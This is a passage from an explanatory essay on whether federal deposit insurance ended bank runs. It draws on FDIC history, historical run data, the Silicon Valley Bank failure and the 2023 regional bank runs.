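| 1930–33 | 2,274 | $334 million |
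| 1934–41 | 58 | $1.1 million |
| 1942–60 | 5 | $0.1 million |

Only nine insured banks failed in 1934, and their depositors lost a total of $19,000. The failure count makes the recovery look smoother than it was, because it leaves out more than 900 other banks that went into receivership or liquidation that year. Those banks had never received a licence to reopen after the 1933 bank holiday, so they were not counted among the year's failures.

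Another 52 banks that were licensed but uninsured failed in 1934. That was roughly one in 30 uninsured commercial banks, compared with about one in 1,500 insured banks. Insurance does not explain the whole difference, because the FDIC had turned away many of the weakest banks.

The FDIC handled 370 failures of insured banks from 1934 to 1941, or about 46 a year. Some runs still occurred. When bank examiners stayed longer than usual, depositors sometimes feared that the bank was about to fail, although these fears were usually groundless.

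Friedman and Schwartz call federal insurance the most important structural change in American banking to result from the 1933 panic. They think it did far more for monetary stability in practice than the creation of the Federal Reserve. In their view, bad banks may have been as common as before, but the authorities now seldom let insured ones fail. They reorganized these banks or merged them with stronger ones, and the FDIC covered the losses on bad assets. Depositors at other banks knew their money was safe, so they no longer had reason to panic when one bank got into trouble. Friedman and Schwartz write that insurance of this kind tends "to reduce the contingency insured against".

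Their first explanation means that the drop in failures overstates how much safer banks had become, because a bank that would have failed in 1932 might disappear in a merger in 1938. Friedman and Schwartz's evidence about cash is therefore more useful for judging whether panics had stopped. Before 1934, a panic always brought a sudden rise in the currency people held relative to their deposits. They found no such rise between 1934 and 1960.

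They also believe that insurance would probably have prevented the panic of late 1930, and with it much of the damage that followed. This judgement is counterfactual, and it depends on their view that panic did much of the harm in the Depression. They write that the Federal Reserve could also have averted the panic by using its powers properly, and they add in a footnote that some other way of making banks panic-proof might have been better than insurance.

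### What else could explain the calm

By 14 June 1933, two days before Roosevelt signed the Banking Act, currency in circulation had fallen to $5.44 billion, close to its January average of $5.33 billion. Almost all the cash that people had withdrawn in February and March had therefore returned to the banks before federal deposit insurance became law, which makes it hard to credit the FDIC with ending the panic.

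But this does not show that guarantees were unnecessary, because the government had in effect already guaranteed the reopened banks. Silber thinks this informal guarantee was more powerful than the FDIC's because it had no limit, so large depositors had no reason to run either. Selgin replies that emergency measures could not restore confidence for good. Some evidence supports him. Americans had held only about $4.2 billion in currency in March 1930, so much of the cash they had withdrawn earlier in the Depression was probably still outside the banks. A lasting guarantee may have been important for preventing another panic, even if it came too late to stop the one that had just happened.

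Deposits grew by $7.2 billion, or 22 percent, in 1934. Most of the increase must have come from something other than hoarded cash, because all the currency in circulation in the summer of 1933 came to less than $5.5 billion. The growth therefore can't be mainly the result of insurance bringing people back to the banks.

#### Fewer weak banks and more capital

Many of the weakest banks had already closed by 1934. The country had almost 17,800 commercial banks at the end of 1932. Fewer than 12,000 had permission to operate when the bank holiday ended in mid-March 1933. About 3,300 more eventually reopened, but over 2,100 closed for good or merged. In its report for 1934, the FDIC listed the earlier closing of weak banks as one reason for the low number of failures, along with government aid and the improving economy. It warned that the low failure rate would probably not last.

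Clearing out weak banks would have reduced failures even without insurance, but it is a less convincing explanation for the end of runs. Depositors still panicked in 1933, after more than 10,800 banks had suspended operations between 1921 and 1932, so closing weak banks had not convinced them that the rest were strong.

The clear-out of 1933 was different in that new capital came with it. The RFC eventually invested over $1 billion in 6,139 banks, an amount equal to a third of all American bank capital in 1933. It asked a few healthy banks to take money they did not need, so that accepting its help would not mark a bank as weak. This capital must have saved many banks from insolvency, which insurance could not do. But the RFC bought few bank shares before December 1933, so these investments do not explain why the panic ended in March. The aid was also not entirely separate from insurance,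 since the FDIC admitted some banks only after they promised to raise more capital.

Banks had also become very cautious. By 1937, cash and government securities made up about 52 percent of their assets, more than twice the share in 1929. The new system faced its first serious test in the sharp recession of 1937 and 1938, and there was no panic. Insured bank failures barely changed, from 75 in 1937 to 73 in 1938. This is encouraging evidence for insurance, but banks holding so much in cash and government securities could have paid many frightened depositors even without it.

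#### Limits on competition and risk

The Banking Act of 1933 banned interest on deposits that customers could withdraw on demand and allowed the Federal Reserve to limit interest on other deposits. It also made commercial banks give up investment banking. The Banking Act of 1935 extended the interest rules to other insured banks and made it harder for new banks to obtain insurance. Flood concludes in *The Great Deposit Insurance Debate* that the lawmakers of 1933 understood that insurance could encourage risk-taking and included several of these provisions to contain it. He describes them as an interdependent package.

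The usual argument for the interest limits is that they stopped risky banks from attracting insured money by offering higher rates. Friedman and Schwartz instead saw the ban as government-enforced price-fixing, and pointed out that a bank wants the best return on its assets whether or not it pays interest on its deposits. Their objection weakens the claim that the limits made banks cautious, but the limits may still have kept insured money from flowing to the most reckless banks.

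If the strict rules that came with insurance did restrain risk, they would help explain why Roosevelt's fears did not come true for several decades. The good record up to 1960 would then reflect insurance combined with those rules, and we could learn little from it about how insurance works without them. The rules explain the end of runs less well, because knowing that a bank paid no interest would have done little to reassure a depositor who feared it was about to fail.

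#### Countries that managed without insurance

Hoover later pointed out that Britain, Canada, Australia and South Africa had no significant bank failures in the Depression, although their governments gave depositors no guarantee. Selgin adds nine other countries, including Sweden, the Netherlands and Spain, that had neither insurance nor a banking crisis in the 1930s. When Canada introduced insurance in 1967, no Canadian commercial bank had failed since 1923.

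These cases show that a country could avoid bank collapses in the 1930s without insuring deposits. They also suggest that having branches made banks safer. Selgin cites research by Richard Grossman, who found that countries with fewer, larger banks, each with many branches, tended to be more stable. Branches did not guarantee safety, though, as the crises in France and Belgium showed.

They do not show that insurance failed to help in the United States, which had thousands of single-office banks. Even if the law had changed, banks would have needed time to merge or to open branches and build up business in new places. Insurance could protect existing depositors within months, but it may have made changing the branching laws less urgent. The FDIC acknowledges that insurance may have helped preserve the state laws that restricted branches, and therefore the single-office banks that had failed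 so often.

#### What depositors do when a bank really is failing

A more direct way to judge insurance is to check whether depositors ran on the banks that failed. Correia and colleagues compared each bank's deposits in its last regular financial report with what remained when it closed. National banks that failed between 1880 and 1934 lost an average of 14 percent of their deposits in that period, and a quarter of them lost more than 20 percent. Commercial banks that failed between 1992 and 2024 lost only about 2 percent.

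This comparison helps separate the effect of insurance from several rival explanations. Better loans, more capital and a stronger economy can explain why fewer banks fail, but they cannot easily explain why depositors leave their money in banks that do fail. Insurance can, because most depositors expect to get their money back even if the bank fails. However, the comparison has no figures for 1935 to 1991, so it cannot show how much depositors' behaviour changed when the FDIC opened, or rule out the effect of later changes in how regulators handle failing banks.

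The steady demand for cash after 1934 is part of a good case that insurance greatly reduced runs by ordinary depositors. The case that insurance caused the whole fall in bank failures is much weaker, since insurance cannot rescue an insolvent bank.

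## How many failures were caused by fear alone

If nearly all the banks that suffered runs before 1934 were already insolvent, the depositors who ran were right, and there were few self-fulfilling forecasts for insurance to prevent. Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner have assembled much of the evidence for this view, drawing on newspaper reports of runs and the records of failed banks' receivers.

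### Four thousand runs in old newspapers

Records of failed banks leave out every run that a bank survived, so they cannot show how dangerous runs were. To find these runs, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, used large language models to search digitized newspapers. They used keywords and a cheap model to narrow 372 million articles to 801,000, then used a better model to pick out those that described a bank in trouble. They then had three models classify each episode from its articles and combined the results by vote. As a check, eight students spent a month looking for runs by hand. The database built from the newspapers contained 94 percent of the runs the students found at national (federally chartered) banks.

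The July revision of the paper, which first appeared in January 2026, counts 3,984 runs on individual banks from 1863 to 1934. The banks survived 2,074 of them, so a depositor who joined a run expecting the bank to fail was wrong slightly more often than right. Only 1,910 of the 10,341 failures in the database involved a reported run, although newspapers probably missed some runs on small banks.

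The comparison of weak and strong banks covers national banks, whose published accounts survive. It ranks each bank by how likely it was to fail, using only its earlier accounts. A bank ranked as weaker if, for example, it had kept little past profit or depended on expensive borrowing. A run raised the chance of failure that year by 59 percentage points in the weakest tenth of banks and by about 10 points in the strongest tenth.

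Strong banks also had fewer runs. About 1.1 percent of the weakest tenth of banks had a run in a given year, compared with less than 0.25 percent of the strongest tenth. Together, these figures imply that roughly one in 150 of the weakest banks had a run and failed each year, but fewer than one in 4,000 of the strongest.

Correia and colleagues conclude that runs "almost never trigger the failure of strong banks". That is true of strong banks as a group, but a strong bank that faced a run was in real danger compared with the average year, when fewer than 1 percent of national banks failed. They think even the estimate of 10 points may be too high, because published accounts could hide fraud or recent losses.

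These results are strong evidence that runs did not destroy banks at random. They don't show that depositors were right about the weak banks, because a weak bank may still be able to pay everyone if depositors wait. In the earlier threshold model, the banks that a run can destroy are the ones just above insolvency, and those banks would also rank low.

### Runs that began with a mistake

Newspapers described 53 runs on national banks that, like the one in Merton's parable, began with misinformation or confusion. Depositors ran on the First National Bank of Minneapolis after newspapers confused it with the First National Bank of Memphis and reported that it had suspended payments. In Los Angeles in 1910, a crowd gathered to see a famous boxer deposit money at the Merchants National Bank, and other people took the crowd for a run. (Diamond's advice about having a large lobby would have been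 useful here.)

Runs of this kind raised the chance of failure by 11 percentage points, which means about six of the 53 banks failed. None of the six was among the strongest third of banks. Banks that failed after a false rumour were not always sound beforehand. In January 1924, a false rumour set off a heavy run on the First National Bank of Clovis, New Mexico. The bank closed, examiners classed all its assets as doubtful, and depositors recovered only 29 percent of their money.

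Six failures is a small sample, and the 11 percent may be too low. The count includes a run only if newspapers explicitly said that the information behind it was false, and reporters would have found that easier to say about a bank that had survived.

The 53 cases also leave out runs that followed trouble at other banks or a general panic. Those runs can be self-fulfilling too, as in Goldstein and Pauzner's model. So although the 53 cases suggest that false rumours seldom destroyed banks, we can't infer from them how many failures fear caused.

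Runs that coincided with a run on another bank in the same city were 14 percentage points less likely to end in failure than other runs, though about 30 percent still ended that way. Runs were more likely to end in failure when many local businesses were failing. Depositors may have been too quick to assume that one bank's troubles extended to its neighbours, but they had better reason to worry when borrowers were going bankrupt.

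### How banks survived without insurance

In the standard models, a bank that suffers a full run fails, but real banks had several ways to avoid failure. According to newspaper reports, banks that survived were more likely than banks that failed to have kept paying depositors, borrowed from other banks or put on a show of strength, such as having a "truckload of cash" delivered. Owners and investors also sometimes put in new money, but about as often at banks that failed as at banks that survived.

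National banks closed in more than half of all runs, often on the first day. In 28 percent of the runs they survived, they suspended payments and later reopened, often after an examination had reassured depositors that the bank was solvent. No law authorized these suspensions, but *Bank Failures*, a review by the same researchers, reports that examiners allowed and even encouraged them when they thought a bank's cash shortage was temporary. This supports Selgin's argument that suspension worked better in practice than it does in the Diamond–Dybvig model.

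Clearinghouses could inspect a member bank's books and vouch for it, or lend it certificates that the members jointly guaranteed. Newspapers mentioned a clearinghouse in about a tenth of runs, and national banks in cities that had one were more likely to survive.

This kind of help works only if banks can tell which other banks are solvent, and they seem to have been good at it. In the German crisis of 1931, most banks lost deposits, but banks withdrew their own deposits almost exclusively from those that later failed. But being able to help was not always enough. The New York clearinghouse performed well in the panic of 1873 but less well in later ones, because its members gave too little weight to the benefits for the banking system as a whole.

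During Chicago's panic of June 1932, depositors ran on both solvent and insolvent banks. In *Contagion and Bank Failures During the Great Depression*, Calomiris and Mason found that the banks that failed had looked different from the survivors at least six months earlier. Investors had already marked down their shares, and the banks were paying different interest rates on their debts. Calomiris and Mason attribute the failures to these banks' weakness when asset values fell, which affected all the banks. They also think cooperation among solvent banks was a key reason other banks did not fail unnecessarily.

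Banks became less likely to survive runs after the Federal Reserve opened in 1914. From 1863 to 1913, 35 percent of the runs in the newspaper database ended with the bank failing. The figure was 60 percent from 1914 to 1928 and 63 percent from 1929 to the bank holiday of March 1933. Correia and colleagues offer two explanations. The Federal Reserve may have prevented many runs on healthy banks, so a larger share of the remaining runs were on insolvent banks. Or it may have weakened the private arrangements that had helped banks survive. If the second explanation is right, the nineteenth-century record is a poor guide to how banks would have coped without insurance after 1934.

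### What failed banks turned out to be worth

The amount a receiver later collects from a failed bank's assets can help show whether the bank was solvent when depositors ran. Receivers of national banks that failed between 1865 and 1934 collected enough to cover, on average, 75 percent of what the banks owed. Creditors lost money in 81 percent of failures. The average recovery was 72 percent for banks that had lost more than 7.5 percent of their deposits just before closing.

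Low recoveries don't prove that a bank was insolvent before it closed, because loans can lose value in receivership, as in the earlier example. A bank that closes also loses its franchise value, which is what its business would be worth beyond its existing assets if it stayed open. *Failing Banks* (2025), an earlier paper by the same three economists, calculates how many banks would have been solvent under different assumptions about these losses.

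Suppose a failed bank owed $90 million and the receiver collected $80 million from its assets. If failure destroyed nothing, the bank was insolvent by $10 million. But if the assets lost a tenth of their value in receivership, they had been worth about $89 million before. If franchise value added another tenth, the total was almost $98 million and the bank was solvent. More generally, suppose the receiver collects *R* dollars, receivership destroys a fraction *ρ* of the assets' value, and franchise value adds a fraction *v*. Then the bank was solvent if *R*(1 + *v*)/(1 − *ρ*) was at least as large as its debts.

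The paper assumes that a bank suffered a run if its deposits fell by more than 7.5 percent between its last regular report and its closure. The last column of the table gives the paper's results for national banks that failed between 1880 and 1934, and the third column follows from the formula.

| Value lost in receivership | Franchise value | Least the receiver could collect per dollar of debt if the bank was solvent | Share of all failures that were runs on solvent banks |
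|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $1.00 | just under 8% |
| 5% | 5% | $0.90 | 13% |
| 10% | 10% | $0.82 | 22% |

The authors consider the assumptions in the top and bottom rows extreme. They have good reasons to doubt that receivership destroyed much value. Receivers were experienced at collecting loans and needed permission from a court and the national bank regulator to sell assets. Half of all receiverships lasted six years or more, so receivers did not have to sell immediately at whatever price buyers offered.

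The 7.5 percent rule may miss some runs. Nearly 40 percent of runs on national banks led to a suspension the same day, and a bank that closed quickly may have kept most of its deposits. Without the rule, the share of failed banks that were solvent rises to 19, 32 and 46 percent under the same three assumptions. These figures overstate the damage from runs because they include solvent banks that closed for other reasons, such as government decisions during the 1933 bank holiday.

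A harder problem is that receivers had to collect loans in an economy that earlier panics may have damaged. The receiver of a bank that closed in 1930 might still have been collecting in 1936. If panics at other banks had pushed down asset prices and ruined borrowers in the meantime, the bank would look insolvent in the receiver's accounts even though fear had caused some of its losses. On the other hand, the calculation ignores the years creditors waited for their money, which makes failed banks look healthier than they were.

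### Was the Great Depression different?

Bank examiners usually recorded why a national bank had failed. *Bank Failures* counts more than 2,000 failures, and fewer than 20 in which the examiners blamed a run or a shortage of cash. They more often cited local economic conditions, losses or fraud. The examiners had seen the banks' books, so their judgement deserves a lot of weight for the period up to 1928. But their records are incomplete for 1929 to 1931, and they gave no causes for 1932 and 1933.

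Other evidence suggests that those years were unusual. *Failing Banks* uses banks' accounts to predict how many will fail in the following year. The predictions are close in many periods, but far more banks failed from 1930 to 1933 than predicted. In the Depression years before the bank holiday, failing banks also lost more of their deposits just before closing, an average of 21 percent compared with 14 percent over the whole period from 1880 to 1934.

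*Categories and causes of bank distress during the great depression, 1929–1933* (Richardson, 2007) analyses the cause that the Federal Reserve recorded for each bank suspension in those years. The Federal Reserve attributed most of the trouble to losses on assets, but its records also suggest that shortages of cash mattered more than in most other periods. A companion article, *Collapse of United States Banking System Great Depression* (Richardson, 2007), finds that panic spread in the autumn of 1930 through runs and through the network of banks that held deposits with one another, and that insolvency then became the main threat as asset values fell.

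In *The Lessons from the Banking Panics in the United States*, Bordo and Landon-Lane put Richardson's data into a statistical model and found that cash shortages played a key role in the bank failures during the panics Friedman and Schwartz had identified.

#### The Bank of the United States

Friedman and Schwartz thought that the failure of the Bank of the United States had made the Depression worse by destroying confidence in other banks. In December 1930, the bank's talks to merge with three other New York banks collapsed. According to a newspaper article in the run database, under *13674. Bank of the United States (New York, NY)*, a merchant who feared that the bank's share price would crash then went to a branch to sell some stock, and bank officials advised against it. The merchant told friends that the bank had refused to buy the stock. The story grew as it spread, a few nervous depositors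 hurried to withdraw their money, and others followed. The state took over the bank on 11 December.

This sounds like a self-fulfilling forecast, and Friedman and Schwartz blamed the Federal Reserve for failing to act. But the problems described earlier suggest that the bank could have been insolvent even if the merchant's story was wrong. According to the magazine Financial History (2026), three former executives received prison sentences, and the judge said that their "personal greed" had brought down a bank with 400,000 depositors. Their crimes don't show whether the bank was insolvent, but they make it hard to accept Friedman's view that it was sound.

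The language models' labels for this case were also inconsistent. One database entry, *Bank of the United States (New York, NY)*, attributes the run to bad news about the bank, while another, *15412. Bank of the United States (New York, NY)*, attributes it to rumour or misinformation. The bank did not have a national charter, so it is not one of the 53 misinformation cases. But the two entries show that such labels can be debatable, and suggest that the database may count some runs twice.

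#### Two Federal Reserve districts

*Bank Failures* describes some of the best evidence that banks failed for lack of cash. Richardson and Troost (2009) compared banks near the border between the Atlanta and St. Louis Federal Reserve districts. The Atlanta Fed lent generously to banks in trouble, while the St. Louis Fed was less willing to lend. Banks on the Atlanta side had significantly fewer suspensions, especially during the panic of 1930, and the local economy recovered sooner.

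An emergency loan gives a bank cash but doesn't reverse the losses on its assets. If every bank that closed had been hopelessly insolvent, generous lending should have made little lasting difference. Some of the banks that the Atlanta Fed helped may have been insolvent and just stayed open longer, so we cannot assume that every suspension it prevented saved a sound bank. Still, the faster recovery suggests that the loans did more than postpone failures.

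### Harm from runs that banks survived

Runs could do lasting damage even to banks that survived them. Correia and colleagues found that deposits and loans at surviving national banks each fell by about 7 percent of the bank's earlier assets and stayed low for more than four years. Banks that suspended and reopened lost deposits worth 15 percent of their assets, compared with about 5 percent for banks that stayed open. The strongest third of banks lost almost nothing.

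Some of this decline may have come from the bad economic news that set off the runs. Runs caused by misinformation help separate the effect of the run from the effect of the news, because a confused newspaper report or a boxer's visit to the bank had nothing to do with the local economy. After these runs, deposits fell by about 5 percent of the bank's assets and recovered within two years. Loans fell by a similar amount but were still down three years later. A false forecast of failure could therefore hurt borrowers even if the bank survived.

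The effects on whole cities were much larger when banks failed. A city's deposits fell by about 30 percent and its loans by 40 percent after a run that ended in failure, while both fell by about 10 percent after a run the bank survived. In 30 large cities between 1917 and 1935, manufacturing fell by 5 to 8 percent after runs with failures and showed no clear decline after other runs. Misinformation runs had no significant effect on a city's total deposits or loans, apparently because depositors moved their money to other local banks. The paper acknowledges that a local slump could cause both the run and the fall in manufacturing, so these figures probably overstate the harm done by the runs themselves.

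### How much of the problem was self-fulfilling

Depositors can respond to bad news and to each other at the same time. *Bank Failures* cites a study by Artavanis and colleagues (2022), who used records of individual depositors in Greece in the aftermath of its debt crisis of 2014 and 2015. They estimated that two-thirds of withdrawals were due to worsening conditions and a third to depositors expecting others to withdraw. The share of failures caused by fear of others withdrawing could be different, because the extra withdrawals might exhaust the cash of a solvent bank that could have met the rest, or might make no difference to a bank that was failing anyway.

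For American national banks, the two main studies allow a rough calculation. About 58 percent of the failures between 1880 and 1934 involved a loss of deposits greater than 7.5 percent. If runs on solvent banks made up 8 to 22 percent of all failures, they made up 14 to 38 percent of the failures that involved runs. The newspaper data suggest that 46 out of every 100 runs on national banks ended in failure. Putting these figures together, the outcomes of 100 runs would be roughly as follows:

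- In 54, the bank survived, so a forecast of failure would have been wrong.
- In 29 to 40, the bank failed but was already insolvent, so the forecast would have been right whether or not anyone believed it.
- In 6 to 17, the run destroyed a solvent bank, so the forecast would have been self-fulfilling.

The two studies define runs differently, so these numbers are only approximate. The challenge to the theory seems largely correct, because most runs did not appear to turn a false forecast into a true one. A reasonable estimate is that fear alone caused between a tenth and a fifth of national bank failures before federal insurance. The share was probably higher in the panic of 1930, when emergency loans seem to have made a real difference. Insurance could have prevented the failures caused by fear alone and much of the damage to banks that survived runs.

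## Runs by depositors who are uninsured or doubt the insurance

Deposit insurance can prevent a run only if depositors are covered and believe they will get their money back promptly. The American limit of $250,000 per depositor at each bank is more than most households have on deposit, but a company may need several times that amount just to pay its staff. Even people whose money is fully covered may run if they doubt the insurer or need their money before the insurer would pay.

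### Continental Illinois and Washington Mutual

In 1984, Continental Illinois was the seventh-largest bank in the United States. Illinois law restricted branches, so Continental had few household customers and borrowed much of its money from foreign banks and large investors, often for very short periods. Federal insurance, then limited to $100,000, covered only about a tenth of its deposits. Continental had also lost heavily on energy loans it bought from Penn Square, an Oklahoma bank that failed in 1982.

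In May 1984, news agencies carried rumours that Continental was close to bankruptcy, and foreign depositors began withdrawing their money. The bank denied the rumours, and its federal regulator said publicly that it knew of no basis for them, but the run grew. On 17 May, the authorities put in $2 billion of capital and promised to protect all depositors and general creditors, regardless of the insurance limit. Withdrawals continued, and that summer the FDIC took majority ownership of the bank. Fast, large runs were possible before smartphones. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) cites Rose's observation that electronic wire transfers have made them possible since at least 1984.

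Washington Mutual had many more ordinary savers, but it too suffered a run. It had made large losses on mortgages, and depositors withdrew $16.7 billion, about 9 percent of its deposits, in the ten days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008. Regulators closed Washington Mutual, which had $307 billion in assets, and it remains the largest American bank failure. JPMorgan Chase took over all the deposits, so even uninsured depositors lost nothing. Eight days after the closure, Congress raised the insurance limit from $100,000 to $250,000.

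### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. Its deposits grew quickly while interest rates were low, and it put much of the money into long-term government and mortgage bonds. The borrowers were likely to repay, but the bonds lost market value when interest rates rose in 2022 because new bonds paid more interest. By the end of the year, according to the FDIC, the unrealized losses on SVB's securities came to 104 percent of its tier 1 capital, which is roughly the owners' stake in the bank. Selling all the securities would have wiped out that stake.

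About 94 percent of SVB's deposits were uninsured, so insurance gave its customers little reason to ignore these losses. Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's chairman, told Congress in testimony quoted by AlterNet that the bank's ten largest accounts together held $13.3 billion.

On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and needed to raise new capital. The next day, investors and depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion, according to Banking Exchange's *FDIC Assumes Control of Silicon Valley Bank*. That was about a quarter of the bank's deposits, and more than twice what Washington Mutual had lost in ten days. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, later told Congress that customers had lined up another $100 billion of withdrawals for 10 March. California's regulator closed the bank that morning.

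The regulator said SVB had been "in sound financial condition" before the run. Banking rules allowed this description because they let a bank record bonds at close to what it had paid if it intended to hold them until they matured. Valuing them this way was reasonable only if depositors left their money in the bank long enough.

At first, the FDIC promised SVB's customers full access only to their insured money. Depositors with more than that would receive part of their uninsured money within a week and a claim on whatever the receiver later collected. On Sunday, 12 March, regulators closed Signature Bank in New York and announced that the government would protect every deposit at both banks. They used an emergency power called the systemic risk exception, which lets the FDIC spend more than usual on a failed bank if the alternative would endanger the wider economy. The Federal Reserve also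 offered to lend to other banks against the full face value of their bonds.

### How bond losses and uninsured deposits combine

The earlier example of the $90 million bank depended on the bank selling its loans in a hurry for too little. SVB's problem was different because it held government bonds, whose market price anyone can look up. A fall in that price can still leave a bank with two possible outcomes, as an example with round numbers shows.

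Suppose a bank owes depositors $92 and has $100 of government bonds that mature in five years and pay 2 percent interest a year. Interest rates rise to 5 percent, and the bonds' market price falls to $87. If everyone withdraws now, the bank is $5 short. If everyone leaves their money there without earning interest, the bank collects $10 in interest and $100 when the bonds mature, so it can easily pay them all. (The example ignores the cost of running the bank.)

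Suppose that all the uninsured depositors leave and the insured ones stay. If half of the $92 in deposits is uninsured, the bank has to sell bonds with a face value of about $53 to pay out $46. The remaining $47 of bonds will bring in almost $52, which is enough to cover the $46 owed to insured depositors. But if $80 of the deposits is uninsured, the bank has to sell $92 of bonds. The other $8 will bring in less than $9, and the insured depositors are owed $12. If more than about $68 of the deposits, or three-quarters of the total, is uninsured, a run by uninsured depositors ruins the bank, so a forecast of failure can be self-fulfilling.

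Jiang, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru (2023) studied this combination of losses and uninsured deposits in *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023*. They estimated that American banks' assets were worth about $2 trillion less than their accounts showed. They then tested whether banks could still cover their insured deposits after some uninsured depositors withdrew their money. A bank passes if *A* − *sU* is at least *I*, where *A* is the market value of its assets, *I* its insured deposits, *U* its uninsured deposits and *s* the share of uninsured deposits withdrawn. Nearly 190 banks would have failed if half of uninsured deposits had been withdrawn.

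In the same study, about a tenth of banks had larger losses than SVB relative to their assets, and about a tenth had less capital, but only about 1 percent relied more heavily on uninsured deposits. SVB's reliance on them is a good explanation of why it was so vulnerable, although the estimates don't predict which banks would fail. A bank's depositors may accept low interest for years, which is worth more to the bank when market rates are high. Cipriani and colleagues mention research by Drechsler and others on this value, which a bank loses when its depositors leave.

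We can't be sure whether SVB was already bound to fail on 8 March. Its losses on securities roughly equalled its capital, and its depositors were mostly businesses that might have demanded higher interest even if they had not run. If depositors had been more patient, the bank could probably have lasted longer and might have raised new capital. The run clearly determined when SVB failed, and the bank might have survived without it.

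### Twenty-two runs in four days

Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner looked for runs in the confidential records of Fedwire, the Federal Reserve system that banks use for large payments. A depositor who withdraws money electronically has to send it somewhere else, so a run appears as an unusually large net outflow. They compared each bank's daily outflow with its normal pattern over the previous year and counted a run if the outflow was more than five standard deviations above average. (The standard deviation measures how much a bank's payments usually vary.) They left out banks with too few payments to judge and banks that had already had such large swings.

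Between 9 and 14 March, 22 of the more than 600 banks that could be examined suffered a run. Five banks had runs on Friday the 10th and 19 had runs on Monday the 13th, including two that had runs on both days. Only SVB and Signature failed that week, so, as before 1934, most runs did not end in failure. First Republic Bank in San Francisco survived until regulators closed it on 1 May.

#### Large depositors did most of the running

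On the days of the runs, the value of payments leaving the affected banks more than tripled, but the number of payments rose by only about 20 percent. At Signature, 1,600 withdrawals totaled $18.6 billion, an average of $11.6 million each. Cipriani and colleagues found almost no unusual activity in the payment system that households mostly use. They cannot rule out that households would have started to run later if the government had not stepped in.

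In May 2026, the FDIC published a staff study of customer records at SVB, Signature and First Republic. According to American Banker's *FDIC*, fully insured retail customers mostly left their money where it was, and at SVB their balances grew. Customers with more than three-quarters of their money above the insurance limit were far more likely to run.

Large depositors also ran more often than other uninsured depositors. At SVB, the top 0.5 percent of depositors held 39 percent of all deposits, and Banking Dive reports that 74 percent of these depositors ran. The study's threshold for this group at SVB was $49 million. At Signature, the top 0.5 percent held 62 percent of deposits, and 65 percent of them ran. At First Republic, they held 50 percent of deposits, and 74 percent ran.

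This pattern supports the idea that insurance stops runs, but large and small depositors also differ in other ways. A company with $49 million has more reason to watch its bank than a family with $10,000, and probably already has an account at another bank. The FDIC's researchers tried to account for insurance coverage and still found that large depositors were more likely to run. Earlier evidence makes it more plausible that insurance itself reduces runs. Martin, Puri and Ufier followed individual accounts at a failing bank and found that both ordinary insurance and a temporary extension of it reduced withdrawals.

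#### Weak banks, but only some of them

The banks that suffered runs were weaker on average. Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024), in *Anatomy of the Bank Runs in March 2023*, compare them with other banks at the end of 2022:

| Average | Banks with runs | Other banks |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 capital as a share of assets | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| Cash as a share of assets | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| Uninsured share of deposits | 49.0% | 39.4% |
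| Share of banks traded on the stock market | 81.8% | 36.5% |

The differences in capital and cash suggest that depositors were responding to real weaknesses. But the two groups overlap a great deal. For example, at least a quarter of the banks in each group held cash worth less than 2 percent of their assets. Many banks that looked worse than the 22 had no run. The researchers conclude that part of the pattern is unexplained and may be due to chance "sunspot" events.

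They also see evidence of coordination in the fact that many of the banks that suffered runs were publicly traded, since a falling share price is the kind of widely seen trigger that Diamond thought a run needs. On the days of the runs, more money tended to leave banks whose shares were falling, which was not true on other days. This link fits the theory of coordination but doesn't prove it, because share prices also contain information about a bank's health, and publicly traded banks may have more of the corporate customers who are quick to leave.

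A plunging share price was not a reliable forecast of a run either. Of the 30 banks whose shares lost more than a fifth of their value, only nine had one.

Most of Friday's withdrawals came after the FDIC announced that SVB had failed. The announcement was true and concerned only SVB, but depositors elsewhere may have drawn conclusions about their own bank or about what its other customers would do. A factual report about one bank can apparently start a run on another without anyone making a forecast.

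#### How the other banks survived

In the standard model, a bank facing a run has to sell its investments early. Most banks that faced runs in 2023 borrowed instead, mainly from the Federal Home Loan Banks, a group of government-sponsored lenders. Among the banks with detailed weekly accounts, the median bank that suffered a run lost deposits worth 4.0 percent of its assets and increased its borrowing by 4.5 percent. Three-quarters of these banks ended the week with more cash than before, and they showed no sign of having sold bonds in a hurry.

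Borrowing removed the immediate shortage of cash, but it did not bring the depositors back. Cipriani and colleagues report in the June 2026 revision that the surviving banks eventually replaced the lost uninsured deposits with insured ones, on which they had to pay higher interest. This made a future run less likely but reduced the banks' profits. In the bond example, the bank's survival depended on customers accepting little or no interest, so a bank with large losses might avoid a run and still lose money slowly.

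#### What the emergency guarantee achieved

The guarantee of 12 March did not end the runs immediately. Depositors ran on 19 banks the next day, a Monday. The payments went out throughout the day, so it is unlikely that depositors had simply scheduled them over the weekend. The government had promised to protect all deposits at SVB and Signature, but customers of other banks could only guess that it would do the same for them.

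Many depositors chose banks they thought the government would never allow to fail. In the week ending 15 March, deposits at banks outside the 25 largest fell by $108 billion, or 1.9 percent, while deposits at the 25 largest rose by $120 billion, according to Axios' *Small bank deposits fall, but not by much* (2023). Caglio, Dlugosz and Rezende (2024), in *Flight to Safety in the Regional Bank Stress of 2023*, found that large banks gained deposits faster than others without raising interest rates. Uninsured deposits grew especially fast at the very largest banks. Deposits above $250,000 had no written guarantee there either, but these customers seem to have trusted an implied one.

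GAO, the investigative agency of Congress, concluded that the government's actions probably helped prevent further instability. Withdrawals from banks outside the 25 largest slowed in the week after the failures and stabilized the week after that. But the Federal Reserve's new lending began at the same time, so we cannot tell from the timing alone how much of the improvement came from the guarantee. Alexander (2023) reported in *FDIC scrutinised over move to cover all SVB deposits* that an advisory panel questioned whether protecting uninsured depositors had been necessary to stop the trouble from spreading. The Monday runs weaken the claim that the announcement calmed everyone, though there might have been many more without it.

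### Insured depositors who ran anyway

Some of the largest depositors who ran in 2023 withdrew money that insurance probably covered. One was a company that keeps homeowners' payments for property taxes and insurance in one large account. The FDIC can insure each homeowner's share of such an account separately, an arrangement called pass-through insurance. An account of $100 million may be fully insured if it belongs to thousands of people with small balances.

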